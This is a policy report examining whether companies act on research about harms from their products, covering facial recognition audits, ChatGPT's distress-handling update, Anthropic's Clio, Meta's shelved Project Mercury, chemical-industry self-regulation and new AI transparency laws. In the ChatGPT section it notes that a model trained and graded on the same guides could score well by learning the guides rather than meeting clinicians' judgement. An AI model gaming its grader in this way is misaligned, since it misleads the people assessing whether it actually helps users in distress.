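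*Saving Face* also raises a less flattering interpretation of the same result, that companies may fix only the tasks on which outsiders have publicly tested them. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology examined 189 algorithms, many of which check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. Labeling gender more accurately does not prevent these false matches, which can lead police to mistake someone for a suspect.

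IBM assembled a more diverse set of faces to address the weaknesses that the audit had exposed. This caused a new problem because IBM took the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and the people in them had never agreed to their use in training facial recognition.

In June 2020 the companies went further than adjusting error rates. IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a federal law. By then, campaigners, shareholders and legislators had all cited *Gender Shades* in their arguments, and several American cities had already restricted the technology. The mass protests against police racism that month probably explain the timing of the companies' decisions.

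In a smaller case, Twitter helped to expose bias in its own image-cropping tool, which chose the part of a picture to display in a preview. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) recounts that independent researchers and Twitter's in-house team both confirmed that the tool favoured white faces, and that Twitter stopped using it for most previews. Users had been posting embarrassing examples since September 2020, months before Twitter published its analysis in May 2021, so the company might have dropped the tool without any study.

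### ChatGPT and users in distress

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of how people relate to ChatGPT emotionally. In one, nearly 1,000 people used the chatbot for four weeks. Those who spent more time with it each day tended to report more loneliness and emotional dependence. The researchers randomly assigned people to topics and to text or voice, but not to amounts of use, so lonely people may have talked to ChatGPT more because they were already lonely.

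Seven months later, on 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to better recognise people in distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI had worked with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians, who wrote ideal answers and rated the chatbot's responses. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, explains how the company wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers, trained the model on them and measured the results.

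| Subject | Users showing possible signs in a given week | Fall in undesired answers, real conversations | Fall in undesired answers, clinicians' ratings | Score on automated test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 0.15% | About 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

Sam Altman had said that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. On that figure, the 0.15 per cent whose conversations contained explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent would be 1.2 million people a week.

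The three measured improvements are large, but each measures something different. OpenAI compared the new model with the GPT-5 version it had released on 15 August, using real conversations, while the clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o. The automated test used cases that OpenAI had chosen because models were likely to fail them. OpenAI used the same guides to train the model and to grade it, so a model could score well by learning to follow the guides even where a clinician would disagree. The clinicians agreed with one another on whether an answer was acceptable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. All these figures measure the chatbot's answers, not whether the people who read them became less lonely or less likely to attempt suicide.

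The system changed, but the reason is much less clear. On 26 August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself in April, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. One week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced a 120-day programme that included parental controls and sending sensitive conversations to more careful models. The Federal Trade Commission began asking OpenAI and other companies about chatbots and children in September, and California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots in October. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, too late to have influenced the update.

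OpenAI said the work had already been under way. The March studies support this, since they came out five months before the Raine lawsuit, and OpenAI based its definition of emotional reliance partly on its own earlier research. The focus on emotional reliance doesn't show whether the research or the lawsuit prompted the changes, because the Raines also accused ChatGPT of fostering dependence. It is plausible that research determined much of what OpenAI measured and trained for, and that the lawsuit and press coverage affected how quickly it acted and how much it announced. Only internal records from before 26 August, such as a schedule for the model update, could test this.

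Publication probably contributed little to the October update. OpenAI released its estimates of how many users were in distress more than three weeks after it had changed the model, so outsiders could not have used them to demand the change. The estimates may be more useful in future, because OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models, and readers can now ask for the next results. In May 2026 OpenAI reported another method, called safety summaries, for detecting a risk of self-harm or violence that becomes clear only over time.

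OpenAI's explanation does not mention any joint commitment, although in 2023 the company had promised the White House that it would prioritise research on societal risks. It refers instead to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on model behaviour, which the company revised to say that ChatGPT should respect users' relationships with other people and pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. OpenAI's own study of public preferences had raised the point about indirect signs that August, but the October announcement does not credit the study.

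The changes also annoyed some customers. In September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded to "strong reactions" from users after OpenAI began testing the system that moved emotional messages to a different model (quoted in Willison, 2025). Those complaints would have given a company that only wanted to please its users a reason to stop.

### What Anthropic found with Clio

Before the Economic Index, Anthropic built Clio, a privacy-preserving tool for studying conversations in bulk. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues presented it in *Clio* (2024). The tool groups similar conversations and arranges the groups into a hierarchy that staff can browse. Because nobody has to specify in advance what to look for, it can reveal misuse the company had not anticipated.

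Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a case from late September 2024 in which a network of automated accounts used similarly structured prompts to produce spam for manipulating search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the pattern across accounts did, and Anthropic removed the accounts.

The study also exposed errors in Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that flag conversations for possible violations. The classifiers sometimes missed harmful material when a user asked Claude to translate it, and they flagged harmless requests, including job seekers' questions about their own CVs and discussions of combat statistics in *Dungeons & Dragons*. Across groups of conversations, Clio's judgements and those of the classifiers had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. Anthropic said it used Clio to highlight these mistakes and help its safety systems flag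 only real violations. It did not report error rates before and after, so the removed accounts are firmer evidence of change than the improved classifiers.

Here the research led directly to action because the same company found the problem, had the power to act and had no reason to wait for outside pressure. Ordinary spam detection might have caught the network eventually, but Anthropic's account of why it was hard to see in individual conversations is convincing. Anthropic also had little to lose by removing the spammers, who use up computing power and damage a company's reputation. It would have been more impressive if Anthropic had used Clio to discover that a popular and profitable use of Claude was harming people, and had then restricted it.

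Anthropic removed the accounts before it published these findings in December 2024, so publication did not contribute to the removal. Publishing them let outsiders learn about the translation gap and the false alarms, which no commitment required Anthropic to disclose.

### The study that Meta stopped

The evidence about Meta comes mostly from people suing it. In November 2025, lawyers for American school districts filed a brief quoting the company's internal documents. According to Carrier Management (2025), Meta had worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 on Project Mercury, a study of what happened when people deactivated Facebook. Those who stayed off it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

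The lawyers alleged that Meta then cancelled further work instead of publishing the result, and told staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings. Horwitz (2025), in *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*, reported that employees had privately assured Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global public policy, that the conclusions were valid. One employee compared keeping quiet to what tobacco companies did when they hid what they knew about cigarettes. The lawyers also alleged that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

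Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed. According to LegalReader, he explained that Mercury was a pilot to test whether researchers could overcome expectation effects, and that it failed. Expectation effects are a real problem here because there is no placebo for leaving Facebook. Participants know whether they have left, and someone who has read that social media makes people miserable may report feeling better after a week away for that reason alone.

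This objection weakens the finding but does not fully explain what Meta did with it. A company committed to open research could have published the pilot with that warning, or tried another design. Hunt Allcott and colleagues had published a similar experiment in early 2020. They paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks and found a small improvement in well-being. However, the school districts' lawyers chose which passages to quote, and Stone called the quotations cherry-picked. The documents behind the filing were not public at the time, but some have since emerged. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that they show Meta rebuffing internal efforts to study social media's effects on teenagers' health.

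In August 2026, a Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that such work should stay private. According to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*, he said a famous leak had taught him that people would misinterpret and misrepresent it. He has a point about incentives, because a company that studies harm creates documents that can leak or be used against it in court, and it can avoid both risks by not doing the research. A promise of open research is supposed to counteract that incentive. Facebook had endorsed the Partnership's tenet four years before Project Mercury, but the tenet covers AI and the study concerned Facebook as a whole, so Meta could argue that the tenet did not apply. Neither side seems to have mentioned the tenet.

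Testimony about Instagram that month described a finding that reached product managers but did not change the product. George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, had found that about two in every 1,000 teenagers used "Take a Break", a reminder to pause after a long session (Stanciuc, 2026, *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*). Meta rejected a proposal to switch the reminder on by default because it expected the change to lower its core metrics. Volichenko said managers feared having to explain a fall in those numbers to their superiors. His account resembles what AI ethics staff told Ali and colleagues about companies that reward teams for improving metrics.

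Meta eventually agreed to much stricter defaults. On 26 August 2026, eight days into a trial, it reached a settlement with state attorneys general worth up to $17.1 billion, according to News From The States. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) lists a two-hour daily limit for teenagers across Facebook and Instagram and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. among the terms. The settlement still needed a court's approval. Meta (2026) presented the agreement as building on its "longstanding efforts" to support teenagers. Internal research helped the states make their case, but through litigation and years after Meta's staff had produced it.

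### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who did the research | Public before the change? | What changed | Other likely causes | Visible part played by a commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender Shades | Researchers at MIT and Microsoft | Yes, after private notice | Three face-analysis services | Planned upgrades, competition | IBM and Microsoft cited the Partnership on AI |
| Twitter's cropping tool | Outsiders and Twitter staff | Outsiders' findings were | Twitter dropped it for most previews | Users' complaints | None |
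| ChatGPT and distress | OpenAI, with MIT and clinicians | Early studies only | Default model and standard tests | Lawsuit, press, regulators | The Model Spec, but no joint pledge |
| Clio | Anthropic | No | Accounts removed, classifiers reviewed | Routine spam control | None |
| Project Mercury | Meta and Nielsen | No | No change reported; Meta ended the study | Not applicable | None |

Publication mattered most where the researchers had no power over the product. Buolamwini and Gebru could not retrain IBM's software, so they relied on embarrassing IBM into doing it. Anthropic's staff could act on a finding the same week. Company research can therefore change a product more directly, but the company can also keep its research from affecting the product without anyone outside noticing, as the school districts say Meta did.

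The cost of the remedy also seems to matter. More accurate face analysis makes a better product, and removing spammers saves money, but making teenagers take breaks reduces the time they spend seeing ads. ChatGPT is a partial exception, since the changes irritated some paying users, but OpenAI was also facing a lawsuit over a death.

There is little public evidence that voluntary commitments played a part in any of these cases. They may have had effects that went unrecorded, but companies generally publicize the promises they keep, and they mostly explained these changes by citing the findings, their users and their own principles.

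All of these cases are also famous, which makes them a biased sample. Suppose researchers publish 200 findings about harmful effects of AI products, and companies change a product after ten of them. Articles on the power of research will describe those ten, and readers will conclude that publication usually works, when only 5 per cent of the findings were followed by a change. If the companies would have made eight of the ten changes anyway, publication made a difference in only 1 per cent of cases. Companies add to the bias because they announce their improvements, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, but rarely announce that they read a study and decided to do nothing.

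Failures become public mainly through leaks and lawsuits, which tend to expose the most damaging ones. The public therefore hears about striking successes and alleged cover-ups, but almost nothing about ordinary studies that product managers find interesting but never act on.

A fairer test would start with a list of findings and trace what followed each one. The list could reasonably begin with the 67 company papers on risky uses and known problems that Strauss and colleagues collected. A researcher could check each paper against the company's later release notes and system cards, ask the staff involved what happened, and count the papers that led to no product change as well as those that did.

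## Voluntary codes in other industries, and the part played by law

Studies of AI companies rarely have a good comparison group, because there are few leading developers and most have signed the same commitments. Comparison groups have been easier to find in other fields. One team ran a randomised experiment on a code of ethics for programmers, and several other teams compared chemical plants whose owners had joined a voluntary programme with plants whose owners had not.

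### An experiment with a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, publishes a code of ethics as a basis for decisions at work. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether reading the ACM code changes what programmers say they would do. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, and were given a short version and a link to the full text.

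Everyone then responded to 11 scenarios, most of them based on questions programmers posted online. In one, a developer can either copy data to a personal hard drive to keep working at home or stay late at the office. Participants picked one of two actions or said they were unsure.

The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. Some scenarios could hardly have shown an effect, since only one of the 63 students would have copied the data. In others, there may have been a real effect. In a scenario about intellectual property, 71 per cent of the professionals who had seen the code chose the same action, compared with 50 per cent of those who had not. But one gap of that size can easily appear by chance among 11 scenarios, and it was not significant after the researchers corrected for this. The experiment is therefore better evidence against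 a large, general effect than against a small one.

The test was also narrow. Both groups had heard that their employer cared about ethics, so the researchers measured only the added effect of the code's text. Participants read the code for a few minutes and reported what they would do at an imaginary company. If a public promise works, it probably works more slowly, by giving staff an argument for a budget or journalists something to quote, and McNamara and colleagues could not have detected those effects.

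A more encouraging result came from a scenario resembling the "Dieselgate" scandal, in which Volkswagen's cars cut their pollution only when their software detected an official test. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had been willing to write such software, while students who didn't mention it were more willing. The study didn't randomly assign which students knew about the scandal, so those who follow such news may simply be more careful. But McNamara and colleagues suggest that examples of what went wrong elsewhere may influence developers more than a code does.

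### Chemical companies that promised to improve

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole chemical industry. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association responded by launching a programme called Responsible Care and requiring all its members to join. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined whether the programme reduced pollution.

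The programme resembles many AI commitments. Members adopted ten principles and more than 100 management practices but set their own targets, so a company could meet the requirement for ongoing waste reduction by using less office paper. Chief executives signed an annual self-assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

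King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which the law requires plants to report their releases. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's weighted releases with those expected of a plant its size in the same part of the industry. For example, if a typical paint factory with 200 workers released 50 units of weighted pollution and another of the same size released 60 (invented figures), the second counted as dirtier than expected.

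The industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but members of Responsible Care improved no faster than they had before the programme, while non-members sped up. Relative to similar plants, members improved more slowly. Anyone who compared only the industry's totals before and after would still have given the programme some of the credit. The companies that joined had also been dirtier to begin with, whereas in the White House scorecard the first companies to sign were mostly the ones already disclosing the most.

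Selection can therefore also make a programme look worse than it is, if companies that struggle to cut pollution join to get help. King and Lenox tried to correct for this by comparing each company with itself over time, and the difference between members and non-members was no longer significant. That method depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it provides only weak evidence.

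*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used a better method. The study looked for things that made a company more likely to join without directly affecting pollution at the plant being measured. An earlier draft gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces a Dow plant in New Jersey to clean up, joining costs Dow less, since it must do some of the work anyway. But that pressure does not directly reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. The study could therefore use conditions at a company's other plants to separate the effect of joining from the reasons for joining.

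They found that plants whose owners joined polluted 15.9 per cent more than equivalent plants whose owners did not. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the gap equals roughly four years of normal progress. The method assumes that a company such as Dow doesn't take cleaner technology developed in New Jersey and install it in Louisiana. In an earlier draft with a smaller sample, they mostly found no difference. It is safer to conclude that the programme failed to reduce pollution than that it made pollution worse.

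Free riding is one explanation. Suppose ten chemical companies share a reputation, and each can spend $10 million on cleaner plants. Each company's spending improves the shared reputation, which is worth $3 million to each of the ten. If all ten spend the money, each gains $30 million for its $10 million. But a company that doesn't spend saves $10 million and loses only $3 million, whatever the others do. Its best choice is to join the programme and benefit from the improved reputation without spending the money. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists free riding among the main challenges for such programmes.

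### A promise with a number and a date

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995. The 33/50 programme was much more specific than Responsible Care, although its target applied to the country as a whole. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) reports that the EPA invited 10,167 firms and 1,294 accepted. More than 82 per cent of those set themselves specific targets, but a firm could miss its target or leave the programme without a penalty.

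The EPA reached its national goal a year early. Between 1990 and 1996, participants' releases fell by 59.3 per cent and non-participants' fell by 42.9 per cent. Researchers disagree about how much of the 16-point difference the programme caused.

Innes and Sam found that joining did reduce pollution. They also found that regulators scrutinised participants less afterwards, although the EPA had said joining would bring no relief from normal enforcement. If companies expected lighter scrutiny, they had a stronger incentive to join than the certificates of appreciation the EPA officially offered.

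Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, came to the opposite conclusion. Among 2,034 plants whose parent companies had all joined the 33/50 program, emissions fell, but the fall was not associated with whether a plant had made its own commitment. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, also used plant-level data but found that participants reduced their releases significantly faster than non-participants.

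The choice of comparison group may explain some of this. In an earlier version of their study, Bi and Khanna included plants whose parent companies had never joined, which makes selection a bigger problem. Vidovic and Khanna left those companies out, but if a parent company responded to its promise by cleaning up all its plants, their comparison would miss the effect.

The programme also allowed free riding within a company, because the EPA recognised the parent as a participant even if only one of its plants took part. Similarly, an AI developer's economics team could earn the whole company a reputation for openness without any product team changing what it does.

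### Sanctions and outside checks

American nuclear operators had more success with self-regulation, according to research by Joseph Rees that King and Lenox cite. Their industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, could pass its private assessment of a plant to the federal regulator. It did this twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The industry was also small, and regulation limited competition, so the threat of sanctions may not explain all the success. Still, King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties administered by "informed outsiders", people outside the industry who know enough to judge a company.

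King later described a similar pattern in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, written for the Tuck School of Business. He wrote that effective programmes discipline members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

Outside checks alone seem to do less. Responsible Care made third-party certification mandatory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant average effect on accidents either.

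One plausible reason is that the auditors certified that a company had a system for managing its pollution, but did not require it to keep pollution below a particular level. The auditors in the White House accord of September 2026 similarly assess whether a developer's controls work as intended. The evidence from the chemical industry suggests that hiring auditors will change little unless somebody also sets a minimum standard and penalises companies that miss it.

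### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Pollution is much easier to measure than openness. Benzene emissions can be compared across plants by weight, but there is no agreed unit for candid research on lost jobs. A future study of AI promises could count published reports, but one frank paper may be more valuable than ten flattering ones, and outsiders can't count the papers a company never wrote. The study would therefore struggle to measure whether companies had become more willing to publish bad news.

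A separate law also made it possible for researchers to evaluate the chemical industry's voluntary programme, by requiring both members and non-members to report their releases. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI developers have no equivalent duty to report how customers use their models or what internal studies found.

AI companies might do better than chemical companies because there are only a few leading developers. Each one bears more of the damage to the industry's reputation, so free riding is less attractive. But AI companies compete harder than nuclear operators did. Publishing unwelcome research can help a rival win customers, so each company has a reason to withhold it even when the industry as a whole would benefit from candour.

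### Promises that forestall law

A company may also make a promise because it expects this to prevent a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled this as a contest between companies and consumers. Consumers need time and money to campaign for a law, so companies can deter them by improving voluntarily until a campaign no longer seems worthwhile.

Consider a developer facing a bill that would oblige it to fund an independent study of AI's effect on jobs and open its records to the researchers. Complying would cost $100 million, and the bill has a 40 per cent chance of passing, so the expected cost is $40 million. The developer could instead promise to publish its own study, at a cost of $5 million. Suppose this persuades enough legislators to wait that the chance falls to 20 per cent. The developer now expects to pay $25 million (5 + 0.2 × 100),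 so the promise saves it $15 million. In general, a promise of this sort pays when

cost of the promise < fall in the chance of a law × cost of the law.

If the bill had only a 4 per cent chance to start with, the promise could save at most $4 million, and the developer would not make it. A credible threat of regulation can therefore produce voluntary action. Maxwell and colleagues measured this threat by the membership of conservation groups, and found that growing membership led companies to reduce their releases of toxic chemicals. Innes and Sam likewise found that firms operating in states with more environmentalists were more likely to join 33/50.

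The public may gain or lose. Suppose the independent study would be worth $200 million to the public and the company's own study $30 million. The public can expect $80 million of benefit without the promise (0.4 × 200) and $70 million with it (0.2 × 200 + 30), so the promise saves the company money but leaves the public slightly worse off. If the company's study were worth $50 million, both sides would gain.

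Maxwell and colleagues identified conditions under which self-regulation makes everyone better off, counting the money and effort people spend on influencing policy. This requires consumers to have some idea of what they are getting. People can check whether a factory has cut its emissions, but they cannot easily tell whether an AI developer's study of jobs left out the worst results. The developer may therefore be able to deter a law by doing much less than a factory would have to.

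### Promises that prepare law

Voluntary codes can also make a law easier to write and pass. Legislators can see what companies manage to do, copy the parts that work, and point to signatories as proof that companies can afford to comply. Signatories have less reason to fight a rule they already follow, and may welcome one that makes their competitors pay the same costs.

Responsible Care gives this argument some support. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) cites an estimate that laws and regulations covered 13 per cent of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75 per cent in 2002. So the programme did not prevent regulation for long. It is harder to say whether the programme made regulation arrive sooner, because Bhopal had already given legislators a strong reason to act.

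The safety framework is the best AI example of a voluntary commitment becoming law. Developers promised in Seoul to publish one, and California made it a legal duty in 2025. The law, SB 53, requires large developers to write, implement and publish a framework, according to a digest by the news organisation CalMatters. Those that fail to do so risk a fine, whereas breaking the Seoul promise risked only embarrassment.

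### What the new AI laws took over

SB 53 also made two other voluntary practices mandatory. According to a California Legislature analysis, the bill requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and to publish transparency reports, which resemble the model reports in the 2023 White House commitments. The law protects whistleblowers as well, which could help if an employee sees that a company's practices bear little relation to its published framework.

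The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. According to a California Assembly analysis, the amendments included lighter reporting requirements for developers with less than $500 million in revenue, a lower maximum fine, and an exemption for misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. Someone who thinks voluntary codes forestall regulation could argue that companies' voluntary record helped them win these concessions, but ordinary lobbying could explain them equally well.

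New York followed with the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, by MultiState, explains that before deploying a new frontier model, developers must publish a transparency report that includes the model's intended uses and restrictions. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework and comply with it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write more detailed rules. The fines are small for companies with that much revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment cut the maximum by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

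Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. Two months after the governor signed it, the companies in the White House accord promised to hire outside auditors. They may have made that promise partly to prepare for a duty they already expected.

The European Union combined a voluntary code with law. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these requirements. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act by other means. Regulators and business customers can obtain much of the documentation, while the public sees less of it.

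| Practice | Earlier voluntary promise | Legal duty by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Seoul, 2024 | California; New York from 2027 |
| Publish a report with a new model | White House, 2023 | California; New York from 2027 |
| Undergo an outside audit | White House accord, September 2026 | Illinois, from 2028 |
| Research societal risks such as bias | White House, 2023 | No general duty in these laws |
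| Publish usage data relevant to jobs | New Delhi, 2026 | No general duty in these laws |
| Consult the public on how AI should behave | Partnership on AI, 2016, in general terms | No general duty in these laws |

The laws turned developers' promises about severe risks into requirements but left their promises about research and dialogue almost entirely voluntary. Under California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025), a "catastrophic risk" involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that gradually reduces the hiring of junior staff, or a recruitment tool that rejects older applicants, would not qualify. The law does provide for a group to design CalCompute, a public computing service for AI research, which could help outside researchers but would not give them companies' usage records.

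Neither argument about voluntary promises has therefore been tested much on research and consultation. The promises have not prepared the way for a law, because legislators haven't copied them. They may have prevented one, but legislators could also have ignored these subjects because catastrophic risks seemed more urgent, or because a duty to hold an open-minded discussion is very hard to write into law.

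### What companies ask legislators for

AI companies' published positions on new laws are mixed, though companies should oppose such laws if their promises exist mainly to prevent them. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the policy statements of five developers in November 2026.

Anthropic wants a federal agency with the power to block a dangerous release, and wants outside assessors assigned at random so that companies cannot pick friendly ones. OpenAI wants every state law to require independent audits, a public safety framework and incident reports. It also wants an existing federal centre to become the main testing body, but does not specify whether the centre could stop a release. Google proposes an industry-funded body under government supervision, to which developers would certify their own models. In 2023, Microsoft supported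 licences for powerful models and annual transparency reports. Meta rejects review before release and argues that the United States could lose its lead through even a month's delay.

Four of the five therefore support some binding rules. This fits the preparing argument, since most of OpenAI's list is things that it and its rivals have already promised. But a company can support a law and still want a mild one. Under Google's proposal, auditors would at first focus on whether a company had followed its own stated process, so a company with an undemanding process could pass easily. A large developer may also support rules because smaller competitors can less easily afford them. Innes and Sam mention a similar motive in the pollution literature, where firms may favour tighter standards because they raise rivals' costs.

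None of the positions that Pielemeier and colleagues summarise includes a duty to consult the public about how a model should behave or to publish unwelcome research on jobs. Their comparison focuses on disclosure, cooperation between governments and slowing development, so it may miss proposals for such duties made elsewhere. Even so, companies that have run public consultations for years do not seem to be asking legislators to require competitors to do the same.

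### Enforcing a promise under existing law

A company's voluntary promise can have legal consequences. US consumer-protection law forbids deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The Commission has often used this law against companies that broke their privacy promises. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated an earlier order about such promises.

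The same reasoning could apply to AI. Suppose a developer advertises that it publishes every bias test it runs, and a hospital buys its model partly for that reason. If the developer has hidden the worst results, it has made a specific false claim that influenced a customer. A member of the Partnership on AI that neglects open research would be much harder to pursue, because it promised only to "endeavor" to uphold the tenets, and few people choose a chatbot because of them. Company lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer vague promises, which carry less legal risk.

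Securities law protects investors in a similar way. A company that sells shares can be liable for false or misleading statements about facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. This protection matters more as developers go public. In its amended registration statement of November 2026, which Lévesque cites in a report for the AI Now Institute, Anthropic disclosed an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in nine months. Investors reading such a filing may well care whether a promised safety process exists.

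However, courts have been reluctant to treat general ethical language as a statement of fact. In 2017 a US appeals court rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard investors brought after the chief executive violated the company's ethics code, because the court considered the code aspirational. A company can also protect itself by warning investors that it may change its practices. That warning would give investors accurate information without making the company publish any more research.

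Corporate purpose is a third route. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the legal structures of leading developers. Google's parent is an ordinary for-profit corporation. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and is now a public benefit corporation, a type of company that combines profit with a social purpose. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation and has a long-term benefit trust. The company's certificate of incorporation commits it to developing AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

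Lévesque argues that despite these differences, the companies all end up resolving conflicts in favour of financial interests because they need so much capital. The law does little to prevent this. In Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, directors of a public benefit corporation must balance profit against the stated benefit and the interests of people the company affects. But only shareholders can sue over that balance, and they must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A translator who has lost work to AI therefore could not sue, though a pension fund with a large enough holding could. OpenAI's nonprofit parent also answers to state attorneys general, who oversee charities and can act without owning shares.

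Even a willing shareholder would have trouble enforcing a duty to benefit humanity, because directors can defend almost any decision as good for humanity in the long term. A company that wanted to bind itself could write a narrower duty into its certificate of incorporation, such as publishing an annual study of its products' effects on jobs, with outside researchers deciding the final text. Shareholders could later vote to remove the clause, but they would have to do it openly.
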